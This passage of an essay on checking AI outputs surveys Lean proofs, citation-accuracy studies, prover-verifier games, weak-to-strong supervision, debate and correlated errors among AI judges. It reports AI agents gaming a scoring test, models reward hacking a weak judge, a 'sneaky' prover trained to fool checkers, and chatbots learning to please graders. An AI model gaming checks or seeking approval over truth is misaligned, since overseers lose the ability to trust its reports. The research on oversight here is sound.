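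Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. For example, an estimate in the written paper uses four extra derivatives, while its counterpart in Lean uses five. They accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem and do not claim that the written proof is wrong, so the mismatch matters little to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true. But a mathematician who wants to reuse the estimate should check it first.

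Translating a proof into Lean can expose human mistakes too. In *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs*, Mejari, Piga and Forgione (2026) formalised a result from a 1999 engineering text and found that it holds only with probability one, although its wording may suggest that it holds in every case.

Some mathematicians have a broader objection. In October 2026, OpenAI released more than 700 AI-written manuscripts that claimed full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue that mathematics advances when people understand and criticise proofs, and that mass-produced proofs overwhelm the few people who can do this. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) writes that almost nobody had understood any of the new proofs at the time. He quotes his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who found one of them impossible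 to read without AI help.

This is a real drawback for mathematics, but it isn't a reason to doubt a theorem that Lean has checked. The results that Lean hasn't checked are more open to doubt, and only about 42% of the main results came with Lean proofs. Experts don't always run the check themselves. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumed that OpenAI had correctly solved a problem he had left open in 2016, and noted that there was "supposedly a Lean formalization".

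### A true theorem about encryption

A correct theorem may not answer the question people care about. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, which is meant to protect data from future quantum computers. An internal Claude model had found the results, including a new quantum attack, and Lean had checked the proofs. In the Number 10 blog post *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), Richard DeMillo notes that the formal results need not match every published claim, and that news coverage described the work as cracking advanced encryption.

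In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a group of cryptographers considered what the result means in practice. They concluded that, against the current American standards, the new attack needs vastly more computation than previously known attacks, which were themselves far from practical. The theorem shows that security would grow much more slowly than experts had believed if engineers scaled up the systems in those standards in a certain way. Lean could confirm the theorem, but it could not determine whether a bank should change its software. For that, the bank needed the judgment of the cryptographers, who recommended continuing to move to the new standards.

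On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their unreleased models had also found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. The companies have not published the details, presumably because attackers could use them. The public can check the lattice theorems but has to take this announcement on trust.

### Code and calculations that anyone can rerun

Most claims about society depend on data, so Lean can't settle them. A tool can instead supply its data and code. If a chatbot says that rents in a city rose by 18% in three years, someone else can run the same program on the same official figures and see whether it gives 18%.

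Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026), in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, propose a procedure for checking research that AI systems produce. They distinguish the claim an author makes, the "artefact" that a computer actually runs, such as a script or a formal theorem, and the verdict it returns. A good checking tool gives reliable verdicts about the artefact, but it can't show that the artefact matches the claim. They would admit a tool only if it meets five conditions:

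1. Its documentation makes clear what its verdicts mean.
2. It has a record of validation, such as tests against known results.
3. It has version numbers, so that others can repeat a run.
4. The AI agent that uses it can see the complete output, including warnings and failures.
5. Users know what its reliability rests on, such as formal proof, exact arithmetic or approximation within stated limits.

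In a small demonstration, Eigner and colleagues checked the claim that the maximum of x·e^(−x) for x ≥ 0 is 0.37. The true maximum is 1/e, about 0.3679. Before running any tools, their system split the claim into two readings: that the maximum is exactly 0.37, and that it rounds to 0.37. The tools refuted the first and proved the second. A system that could choose its own reading might have picked the easier one and reported success. Only the claim's author can say which one they meant.

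Eigner and colleagues also describe a version for statistics, which runs each analysis in both Python and R and compares the results. If the results match, the arithmetic is probably right. But if the rent figures left out new leases, both programs would produce the same misleading 18%. The same AI writes both programs, so it could misread a claim the same way twice. The demonstration covered only two claims, too few to show how many errors the procedure would catch.

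### What a citation shows

Chatbots usually give links to sources with their answers, which leaves readers to check whether each source exists, whether it supports the answer, and whether it is right.

Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* describes an early test, published in March 2025. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave excerpts to eight AI search tools, and asked each tool for the article's headline, publisher, date and link. An ordinary Google search found the original within its first three results every time, but the AI tools got more than 60% of the 1,600 queries wrong. Perplexity was the most accurate, with 37% wrong, and Grok 3 the least, with 94%. Several tools invented links, and most answered even when they should have declined. The versions tested are now out of date, and tracing an excerpt is a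 different task from finding support for a claim.

Chatbots that search the web now seem to invent links rarely. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) examined conversations donated by users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and found that 1–2% of the cited links were invented. The chatbots took most of their links from search results, which left fewer opportunities to invent them.

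A bigger problem is that the source may not say what the chatbot claims it does. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports and checked each citation with software, using AI judges for the last two columns below.

| Model | Link works | Page is on the topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% |
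| GPT-5.2 | 98% | 92% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| OSS-120B | 84% | 69% | 24% |

Someone who clicks a link and glances at the page will usually find a working page on the right topic, but with GPT-5.4, that page supported the claim less than half the time.

These figures may be too harsh, because the software applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, although the citation may have been for only the last one. The final column, which the researchers call "factual accuracy", measures only whether the cited page supports the claim, so a false claim passes if the page makes the same mistake, and a claim the page doesn't mention fails even if it is true.

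Letting two AI models search more made their citations less reliable. When Onweller and colleagues raised GPT-5.4's limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of its claims that the cited page supported fell from 79% to 17%. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80% to 58%. The links still worked and the pages were still on topic, so a reader who only glanced at them would not have noticed the decline.

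Other measurements vary widely:

- *DeepTRACE* (2025) found that 40–68% of citations were accurate in three AI search engines, and 79% in the best "deep research" tool, a kind that searches at length before writing a report.
- *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark on which accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search.
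- In the donated conversations, the citation right after a claim supported it only 30–46% of the time. Other pages the chatbot had found supported many of the remaining claims, but at least 15–20% of all claims had no support in any of them.

Different rules and tasks probably explain much of this variation. None of these studies covers the strongest models available in December 2026, which may do better.

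Even a page that supports the claim may be wrong. For example, a chatbot can accurately report what a page from the Kremlin-linked Pravda network says about Ukraine. A citation lets the reader rely on the page instead of the chatbot, which helps only if the reader has more reason to trust the page. For a voting deadline, the state's website is good enough, but for a contested medical claim, the reader may need to compare several sources.

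### Training models to be easier to check

Developers can also train models to give answers that weaker checkers can verify. One method is a prover–verifier game, in which a strong model, the prover, tries to convince a weaker one, the verifier. In 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with school maths problems:

1. The verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using problems with known answers.
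2. A "helpful" prover earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier.
3. A "sneaky" prover earns rewards for wrong solutions that convince it.
4. The verifier trains again on the provers' new solutions, and the cycle repeats.

The sneaky prover is there to improve soundness, because it shows the verifier errors that it would otherwise miss.

The researchers then asked people to judge solutions under time pressure. As training went on, people got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, but the sneaky prover also got better at fooling them. Training a model only to get the right answer made its solutions less clear. People made nearly twice as many errors when checking solutions from a model heavily trained this way as they did with a less heavily trained one.

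The model trained to produce checkable solutions gained about half as much accuracy as the one trained only for correct answers, a loss the researchers call a "legibility tax". A developer might avoid this loss by keeping the more accurate model and training a second one to rewrite its solutions clearly. A harder problem is that training the verifier requires known answers, and many of the questions people most need help with don't have them.

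Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues took a stricter approach in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024). They replaced the trained verifier with a fixed procedure that they could prove was sound. They then trained a small model to find the largest number that divides two others and to prove its answer. For 126 and 210, the answer is 42, and the model can prove it by pointing out that

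42 = 2 × 126 − 210.

It is easy to check that 42 divides both 126 and 210. Any number that divides both must also divide 2 × 126 − 210, which is 42, so it can't be larger than 42. The best version of the model proved about 96% of its answers, and no wrong answer could pass the check. A trained verifier offers no such guarantee, because it may accept a wrong answer that uses a trick missing from its training data. Nobody has a fixed procedure for checking answers to most of the questions people ask.

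### Selective evidence

No proof can settle what caused a war or whether a city should build a bypass, although some of the facts involved can be checked. Checking also takes time. Verifying an answer's 20 citations at three minutes each takes an hour, and few people click on even one.

An answer can also mislead even when all its citations are accurate. Suppose 12 equally good trials have tested a drug, and four found a benefit while eight found none. A chatbot says the drug works and cites only the four that found a benefit. Those trials are real, their results were reported honestly, and the chatbot describes them accurately. A reader who checks every link will become more confident in a conclusion that the evidence as a whole doesn't support.

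The reader has to search for the other eight trials to discover them, so checking the answer is no longer easier than finding it. The chatbot could help by publishing its search terms and its rule for including studies, as medical researchers do in systematic reviews. Someone could then rerun the search and see what the chatbot left out.

### Can a few checkers protect everyone?

Defenders of checkable answers can reply that most people don't need to check anything, because a few motivated people can check and warn everyone else. This works well when everyone sees the same claim. If 10,000 people read an article and each has a one in 1,000 chance of checking it properly, at least one almost certainly will.

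Even when anyone can check an answer, the right people have to look. In 2014 researchers found Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used encryption software. Anyone could read the code, but the flaw had gone unnoticed for about two years.

The reply is weaker for chatbots, because they write a new answer for each user. Suppose a chatbot gives a million people different answers, 5% of the answers misstate a source, and one reader in 100 checks. The checkers will catch about 500 of the 50,000 faulty answers, but that doesn't help the other 49,500 people who got one. If somebody collected the checkers' reports, 500 errors would be more than enough to estimate how often the chatbot misstates its sources. But anyone who relied on that estimate would be trusting the chatbot's track record instead of checking its answer.

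Software could run some checks for everyone. If a chatbot quoted the exact sentence it relied on, its app could search the cited page for those words and flag any quotation it couldn't find. This would take a fraction of a second and wouldn't need another AI model to judge the result. It would catch invented quotations, but not real ones taken out of context.

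## Judging tools that know more than their judges

A program can check whether a page contains a quotation, but not whether a tool has found the real cause of a war. As AI tools improve, people will bring them more questions that no available expert could answer as well. That leads to the following argument:

1. To find out how reliable a tool is on some kind of question, people need either a judge who is at least as good at those questions or a way to check the answers.
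2. On some questions they will have neither.
3. The best judge available will then be another AI.
4. Finding out how reliable that AI is requires another judge or another check.

The bootstrapping problem is how anyone can supervise a system doing a task they can't do themselves, a question the computer scientist Julian Michael raised with Quanta Magazine.

The philosopher Jonathan Vogel imagined a driver who never checks her fuel gauge against anything else. Whenever it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full and counts this as another correct reading. After a hundred readings the gauge has a perfect record, but she has learned nothing about its accuracy. The lawyer who asked ChatGPT whether its invented court cases were real made a similar mistake.

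William Alston called this kind of reasoning epistemically circular, and argued that nobody can avoid it entirely. We can't show that our senses are generally reliable without using them at some point. Alston thought such an argument could still justify its conclusion if the senses are reliable. But a fortune-teller could defend a crystal ball in the same way, so circular arguments don't help anyone choose between sources. The bootstrapping problem is therefore a reason to look for evidence that would come out differently if the tool were bad, rather than a reason to distrust AI in particular.

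### Trust earned where answers can be checked

In 1609 Galileo showed Venetian officials distant ships through his telescope, and they could confirm what they saw by waiting for the ships to arrive. When he reported moons around Jupiter the next year, the astronomer Martin Horky complained that the telescope worked very well on Earth but gave false images of the sky.

In *Project ideas*, Finnveden proposes earning trust in AI the way Galileo earned trust in his telescope. Researchers would find methods that give right answers where the truth is known, then apply them where it isn't. AI is easier to test this way than people are, because developers can control what a model has seen. For example, they could train a model only on text written before a certain year and ask it about later events.

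The proposal assumes that a tool that behaves well on checkable questions will also behave well on the rest. Optics gave astronomers some reason to expect this of a telescope, since a lens bends light from Jupiter like any other light. There is no comparable theory of AI models, and a model's behaviour can also depend on who is checking. Suppose Tool E gives the answer the evidence best supports, while Tool F gives the answer graders are most likely to approve. When the graders know the truth, both tools give the same answers. Goldman's ratio is then one, so even 10,000 correct answers don't help graders tell the tools apart.

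Ordinary training could produce something like Tool F. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues warn in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) that if graders can't tell true answers from false ones, rewarding the answers they like teaches a model to sound truthful.

Evaluators could look for a Tool F by asking questions that seem uncheckable but whose answers they secretly know, such as the result of an unpublished drug trial. This works for facts that somebody has already discovered, but not for moral questions, because nobody has an established answer to compare with the tool's.

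### Weak supervisors and strong models

Experiments on weak supervision give some evidence about what carries over. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), researchers at OpenAI let a small model stand in for people and a large one for a future AI that knows more than they do. The small model learned a task from correct answers, then labelled new examples, making many mistakes. The large model trained on those labels. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives the usual measure of success:

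performance gap recovered = (trained strong model − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor).

The ceiling is the large model's score when it trains on correct answers instead of the supervisor's. If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90%, and the large model scores 75% after training on the supervisor's answers, it has recovered half the gap.

On language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a model about as good as GPT-2 typically closed about half the gap between that model's performance and that of GPT-4 trained on correct labels. It closed nearly 80% of the gap when training also encouraged it to be confident in its own answers. Results were much poorer at predicting which chatbot replies people prefer.

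A student model can outperform the teacher that labels its training data because it already has knowledge that the teacher lacks. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) explores this explanation. The labels show the student what the task is, and it learns little from mistakes that follow no pattern. But a capable student can learn a mistake that the teacher always makes, and human errors about history and politics often follow patterns.

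Two further results are discouraging. In *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), supervision worked better when the weak and strong models were closer in size, but people may one day have to supervise systems far more capable than they are. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues found in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) that when the new questions differed from the training examples, the strong model often did worse than its weak supervisors. Their remedy, which learns which of several supervisors to rely on, beat the alternatives by more than 30% on such questions.

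The most striking positive result comes from Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). Two researchers spent a week tuning existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap on a test of chatbot preferences. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, for about $18,000, and recovered 97%. Their best method partly carried over to other tasks, recovering 94% on maths and 47% on code. Their second-best method recovered 75% on maths but worsened results on code. When Anthropic tried one of the top methods on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, it found no significant improvement.

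The agents also tried to game the test. One found that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, so it skipped the teacher and had the strong model pick that answer. Anthropic disqualified such entries.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues explain in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that the agents could submit unlimited attempts to a scorer that held the correct answers. The weak teacher therefore wasn't the only source of supervision. On questions without known answers, nobody could calculate the score that guided the agents' search.

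### Debate before a weaker judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two AIs argue for opposing answers while a person or a weaker AI decides who wins. For example, two AIs might disagree about the total of a million invoices, which the judge has no time to add up. Each AI must give a subtotal for each half of the pile. If an AI's total is wrong, at least one of its subtotals is wrong, so its opponent can point to that half, and the two AIs split that half in the same way. After 20 divisions, they are arguing about one invoice, which the judge can read.

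In theory, debate makes a judge much more powerful. A judge with limited time can check answers to problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. Irving and colleagues showed that if both sides argue perfectly, the same judge could settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that mathematicians believe is much larger. But an argument about the causes of a war doesn't divide into parts that can be checked separately, as a pile of invoices does, and a dishonest debater may build an argument so complicated that nobody can find the flaw.

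Irving and colleagues' first test used a program that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when debaters chose which pixels to reveal.

The first experiments with human judges were disappointing. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) found that showing people one argument for each of two answers did not improve their accuracy. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, by the same group, found that adding a round of counter-arguments did not help either.

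Longer debates worked better. Michael and colleagues recruited experienced student debaters to argue about a story that they had read and the judge hadn't. The debaters could show the judge short quotations from it. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar test with AI debaters. Both studies compared debate with a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

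| Judges | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, human debaters (Michael and colleagues) | Not tested | 74% | 84% |
| People, AI debaters (Khan and colleagues) | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI models, AI debaters (Khan and colleagues) | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues also found that more persuasive debaters made AI judges more accurate, while more persuasive lone advisers made them less accurate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone deciding whether to accept one chatbot's answer is in the same position as a judge with a lone adviser. Real chatbots aren't told to defend the wrong answer half the time, so these experiments exaggerate the danger. Still, a user could reasonably ask a second chatbot to attack the first one's answer.

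These gains may have come largely from the debaters revealing parts of a text that the judge couldn't see. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) avoided this by using programming problems and logic puzzles that the judge could read in full. Adding a critic helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Further rounds of argument had no measurable benefit, so one good critique may be enough.

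Debate can also help on subjects where people already have strong opinions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that debate beat a single adviser by 4–10% on claims about COVID-19 and climate change. People with mainstream views gained up to 15.2% in accuracy on the COVID-19 claims, while sceptics gained 4.7%.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technical subjects. About half of them began with a false belief, such as that supersonic airliners had never existed. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser made no significant difference. But each question had only two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. The percentages imply that about 92 people judged these debates, which gives a margin of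 error of 10 points. Debate seems to have weakened false beliefs, but the judges may still have done no better than guessing.

AI judges in the same study had mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be chance. The much smaller Gemma 3 4B fell from 72% to 48%.

Debate may be more useful for training models than for grading single answers. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model on maths problems, using a weaker judge model's verdicts as the reward. Without a critic, the model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Adding a critic kept the judge accurate for much longer and raised the trained model's peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% when the reward came from the correct answers.

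The critics could fool the judge too. In early runs they wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, until the researchers limited them to 150 words. The researchers could see that something had gone wrong because they knew the right answers, but a developer using debate to train a model on political philosophy might not notice.

### When the judge is another AI

AI judges are already common because they are quick and cheap. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which strong AI judges agreed with people's preferences more than 80% of the time. The study also found that the judges' verdicts could depend on the order of the answers, and that they favoured longer answers and answers they had written themselves. Agreement with people's preferences is weak evidence that an AI can judge hard questions, since people may prefer the wrong answer.

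*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested using one model's answers as the answer key for grading others. The judging model overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

In an invented example, a judge answers 80 of 100 multiple-choice questions correctly. A strong tool gets those 80 and 15 others right, while a weak tool gets only 60 of the 80 right. When a tool and the judge are both wrong, they choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, the average Kim and colleagues found for pairs of models on one set of questions.

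| | Really correct | Marked correct by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Strong tool | 95 | 83 |
| Weak tool | 60 | 72 |

The judge's scoring shrinks the real gap of 35 points to 11. The judge marks down 15 of the strong tool's correct answers because it gets those questions wrong itself. If the strong tool improved further on the questions the judge gets wrong, its score would not rise and could fall.

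A judge does better if it can recognise a good answer it couldn't have produced. Even then, its marks need checking against a sample of questions with known answers.

### Do three opinions count as three?

People can also ask several tools the same question. If three tools are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong only 0.1% of the time. If they always fail together, all three will be wrong 10% of the time.

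*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured the errors of three strong models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each picked the better of two answers 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. The middle row below applies that correlation to the three tools on yes-or-no questions, using the beta-binomial, a standard statistical model of shared errors.

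| Errors | All three wrong | Chance that a unanimous answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.1% | 0.14% |
| Correlation of 0.56 | 4.5% | 5% |
| Identical | 10% | 10% |

A single tool's answer has a 10% risk of being wrong. Because the tools' errors have a correlation of 0.56, agreement among all three only halves that risk. If the errors were independent, agreement would cut it by a factor of about 70.

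Larger panels don't help much. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how one sentence relates to another, for instance whether it contradicts it. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so they were worth only

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2

independent judges. When all nine agreed they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent judges would have been right 99.99% of the time. But the "right" answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which people disagreed. Some of the models' shared errors may have been reasonable minority opinions.

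Legal questions have firmer answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

Buying tools from different companies does not guarantee that their errors will be independent. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a Gemma model and a Qwen model, which come from different developers, made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. Choosing models for their measured differences works a little better. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) found that this reduced wrong majority answers on all ten benchmarks, but by at most 4.3 per 100 questions.

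*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that whether models agree "too much" depends on what we compare them with. For example, two students who never met will both fail the hardest exam questions, so their shared failures aren't evidence of copying. This is a fair objection to claims about why models err alike, but it doesn't make their agreement more reliable. If three tools fail on the same hard questions, their agreement on a hard question is weak evidence, whatever the reason for the failures.

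Some measurements exaggerate the problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between three models' forecasting errors, where the error is the forecast minus the outcome. Two forecasters who always said 50% would have perfectly correlated errors on that measure, because their forecasts are compared with the same outcomes. Mistakes in an answer key also make accurate models seem to fail together, because their correct answers are all marked wrong. Hossain and colleagues found that adding mistakes to their key barely changed the correlation among ten weaker judges. But those judges were wrong 37% of the time, and a few mistakes in the key would matter more for models that are wrong only 8% of the time.

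Disagreement between tools is often more informative than agreement. When two tools give incompatible answers, a user who doesn't know the truth can still tell that at least one is wrong. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) suggests having groups with different politics train their own truth-seeking AIs to see whether the answers converge. Convergence would be good evidence that no single group had slanted the result, but weaker evidence that the result was true, because the AIs would probably still learn from much of the same text.

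### Undetected drift and misplaced loyalty

*AI for AI for Epistemics*, by the research organisation Forethought, describes two dangers that follow from all this. The first is epistemic misalignment, in which powerful tools steer people's thinking away from the truth without anyone noticing. Even if the AI doesn't seek power, a developer could cause this by training a tool on a slightly wrong measure, as Goodhart's law would predict.

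The danger grows if AI systems judge and train their successors. Suppose each generation inherits a fixed share of the last one's hidden errors and adds new errors on 1% of questions. In the long run, the error rate settles at

1% / (1 − share inherited).

If half the errors survive each generation, the error rate levels off at 2%. If 90% survive, it levels off at 10%, and if all of them survive, it rises by one percentage point every generation. Nobody knows what share survives on questions without ground truth, because measuring it would require knowing the answers.

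The second danger is trust lock-in, in which a tool keeps public trust it doesn't deserve because people already rely on it. Somebody with an agenda could build such a tool, but Forethought thinks it is perhaps more likely to be a mediocre early product. People trust the tool because everyone uses it, so they keep using it, and when they ask it about a rival, it recommends itself. Finnveden adds that some people may ask their AI assistants to shield them from views that they find reprehensible but that may be correct.

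Lock-in is more likely when users can't see that a competing product is better. When people left AltaVista for Google, they could see within a few searches that Google's results were better.

How serious each danger is depends on how much ground truth is available. Forecasting has plenty, at least in the short run, so Forethought worries less about hidden drift there and expects good tools to build visible track records. For tools that track misinformation, its main concern is trust lock-in. Many false claims are checkable, but a tool that millions of people trust to settle disputes would have great influence and be hard to dislodge if it turned out to be slanted.

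Conceptual research is the worst case for epistemic misalignment. An AI might propose a new account of what makes a being conscious, and readers might find it illuminating. That feeling is poor evidence that the account is right, and training a tool to produce that feeling would reward persuasiveness. A mistake could do great harm, since people might use the account to decide whether AI systems deserve moral consideration.

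### People have relied on better judges before

An optimist can reply that people have always depended on sources they couldn't match. Marchal and colleagues add, in line with reliabilism, that a source can yield justified answers without understanding anything. A thermometer, for example, gives reliable readings without understanding heat.

The telescope also supports the optimist. Nobody in 1610 could see Jupiter's moons without one, yet astronomers soon had good reason to believe in them. By the end of the year, several astronomers had seen the moons through their own telescopes, including Jesuits in Rome who had been doubtful at first. Astronomers later learned to predict where the moons would be on a given night. They could therefore establish that the telescope showed them more than they could see unaided, without needing someone with better eyesight to confirm it.

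AI tools can earn trust in the same way when their answers lead to predictions or to experiments that others can repeat. People can then check the result without being able to judge the reasoning, as Goldman's customer could with the repaired air conditioner. This makes the first premise of the bootstrapping argument less of a problem than it seems.

The comparison is weaker in other ways. Companies train chatbots partly on people's approval, so a chatbot can learn to please its users, which a telescope can't. Unlike chatbots, human experts don't all learn from nearly the same text, and they have rivals who gain by exposing their mistakes.

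Trust in experts has also been badly misplaced. Doctors bled patients for about two thousand years, and experts widely agreed on the practice while many patients recovered anyway. Confidence in it began to weaken in the 19th century, when physicians such as Pierre Louis compared patients bled early in an illness with those bled late. The evidence they needed had been available all along, because doctors could count which patients lived and which died, but nobody yet knows what to count to test a theory of consciousness.

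## Proposals for combining the evidence

Each kind of evidence about AI tools misses faults that another kind would catch. Several groups have therefore proposed institutions or software to gather the evidence in one place and keep it current.

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) made an early proposal with three roles. A certifier examines a system before release and judges whether it reliably tells the truth. After release, an adjudicator rules on statements that people challenge. Testers, modelled on consumer-protection bodies, try to get the released system to say false things and publish what they find. The testers would make it harder for a company to certify one system and release another, and would find falsehoods for the adjudicator to consider.

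The adjudicator would look for "negligent falsehoods", statements that AI systems at the time should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false, so the standard would rise as AI improved. Evans and colleagues chose to judge what a system says rather than what it believes, partly because a system rewarded for stating a falsehood could pass an honesty test by coming to believe it.

### Software that checks everyone

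Forethought sketches tools that would automate much of this checking. "Community notes for everything" would extend X's Community Notes to the rest of the web. AI would write the notes, and a classifier would predict whether a large majority of readers would find each one helpful, so a note could appear before anyone had rated it. Forethought guesses that covering one post would cost between 1 and 10 cents, or at most a thousandth of a cent per reader if 10,000 people read it.

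Reliability tracking would give politicians, pundits and companies a track record. Software would collect a person's public statements, sort a sample into factual claims, predictions and promises, and have an AI score each one. Forethought expects this to cost from a few cents to hundreds of dollars per person. Because many claims are vague, it suggests averaging over the plausible readings. People could protect their scores by saying only dull things or by deleting claims that turned out wrong, so the tracker would need to record both behaviours.

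Forethought also proposes scoring AI systems publicly on "epistemic virtues", using flip tests, calibration scores and tests for flattery. One test, for a "pedantic mode", lists every claim that a careful reader could take from an answer and checks each against sources. The sentence "Waiting times fell after the minister's reforms" could fail this test even if waiting times did fall, because many readers would conclude that the reforms caused the fall.

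Provenance tracing would follow a claim back through its citations to the original data and score each link. It could reveal that five news articles all rest on one press release. But mistakes add up. If the software traces each link correctly 95% of the time, it gets all five links in a chain right only 77% of the time.

Forethought worries more about how people will respond to these tools than about the technology. The tools do the most good if many people use them, but few people would seek them out. Forethought suggests building them into browsers and social media, or aiming them at experts, whose use of them could benefit everyone else, just as weather satellites improve forecasts for people who never look at satellite data. People with bad ratings might also sue or set up rival trackers. Forethought thinks a transparent method would help in court, though NewsGuard's experience suggests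 that even a rater that publishes its criteria can face expensive disputes.

### Credentials, logs and sanctuaries

Marchal and colleagues, the Google researchers, are more concerned with AI agents that get their information from other agents. They propose that each agent carry an unforgeable credential showing the agent's owner, model version and main training data. When one agent queried another, both would log the exchange, and the second would sign its answer and list its sources. If two agents disagreed, a third could examine their logs and give a verdict, which would also be logged.

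They also propose "knowledge sanctuaries", protected collections of scientific, historical and cultural knowledge that people have vetted. Libraries, universities and heritage organisations would maintain them. If AI-written text filled the web with copies of the same mistake, people and AI systems would still have an independent source to check against.

Marchal and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in the scheme. It would have large gaps if a major developer opted out, and governments or companies could use the records for surveillance. People could also cast doubt on a genuine photograph because it lacks a label. Even with full adoption, a signature proves who produced a claim, not that the claim is true.

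### The full epistemic stack

The Future of Life Foundation (FLF) wants to build a "full epistemic stack" with three layers. The first collects sources and records where they came from, the second maps which claims support or contradict each other, and the third helps people decide what to believe. Anyone could reuse the first two layers, so people investigating a question would not have to start from nothing.

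In 2026 FLF ran a competition for working parts of the stack and awarded more than $200,000. FLF asked entrants to help people reason about the origin of COVID-19, whether the Large Hadron Collider could create a dangerous black hole, and whether eggs are healthy. Six analysts had already applied Bayesian methods to the same evidence on COVID-19's origin, and their results differed by up to 23 orders of magnitude. A shared map of the evidence could have shown which assumptions caused the differences, though it would not have made the analysts agree.

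*$5,000 and other good things I got from FLF's Epistack contest* (Lewis, 2026), written by one of the winners, describes a tool called HowTruthful. It shows a statement with a truthfulness rating on a five-point scale, above the arguments for and against. Each argument has its own rating and its own page of arguments, so a reader can examine the reasoning in more depth.

By late 2026, parts of most of these designs existed, but nobody seems to have joined them into one system.

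| Design | What existed by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Community notes for everything | AI-written notes on X, but apparently nothing similar across the web |
| Reliability tracking | Early prototypes for public figures, and full records for AI forecasters |
| Scores for epistemic virtues | Separate tests of flattery, slant and calibration |
| Provenance tracing | Origin labels for some media, and research systems for claims |
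| Agent credentials | Designs and partial standards |
| Knowledge sanctuaries | A proposal, though libraries already hold much of the material |
| Full epistemic stack | HowTruthful and other competition entries |
| Certifiers and adjudicators | Safety audits, but no widely recognised seal for accuracy |

### A public file on one tool

A simpler way to combine the evidence is a public file on each tool. Suppose Tool G answers questions about health policy, from who qualifies for free prescriptions to whether private insurers should run more hospitals. An independent registry keeps this file on it, with invented results:

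| Entry | Result for version 4.2 | Failure it could expose | When the version changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version history | In use since 3 September, with a hash of its system prompt | An unannounced change | Add the new version |
| Ownership | A health insurer owns 30% of the company | A motive to slant answers | Keep |
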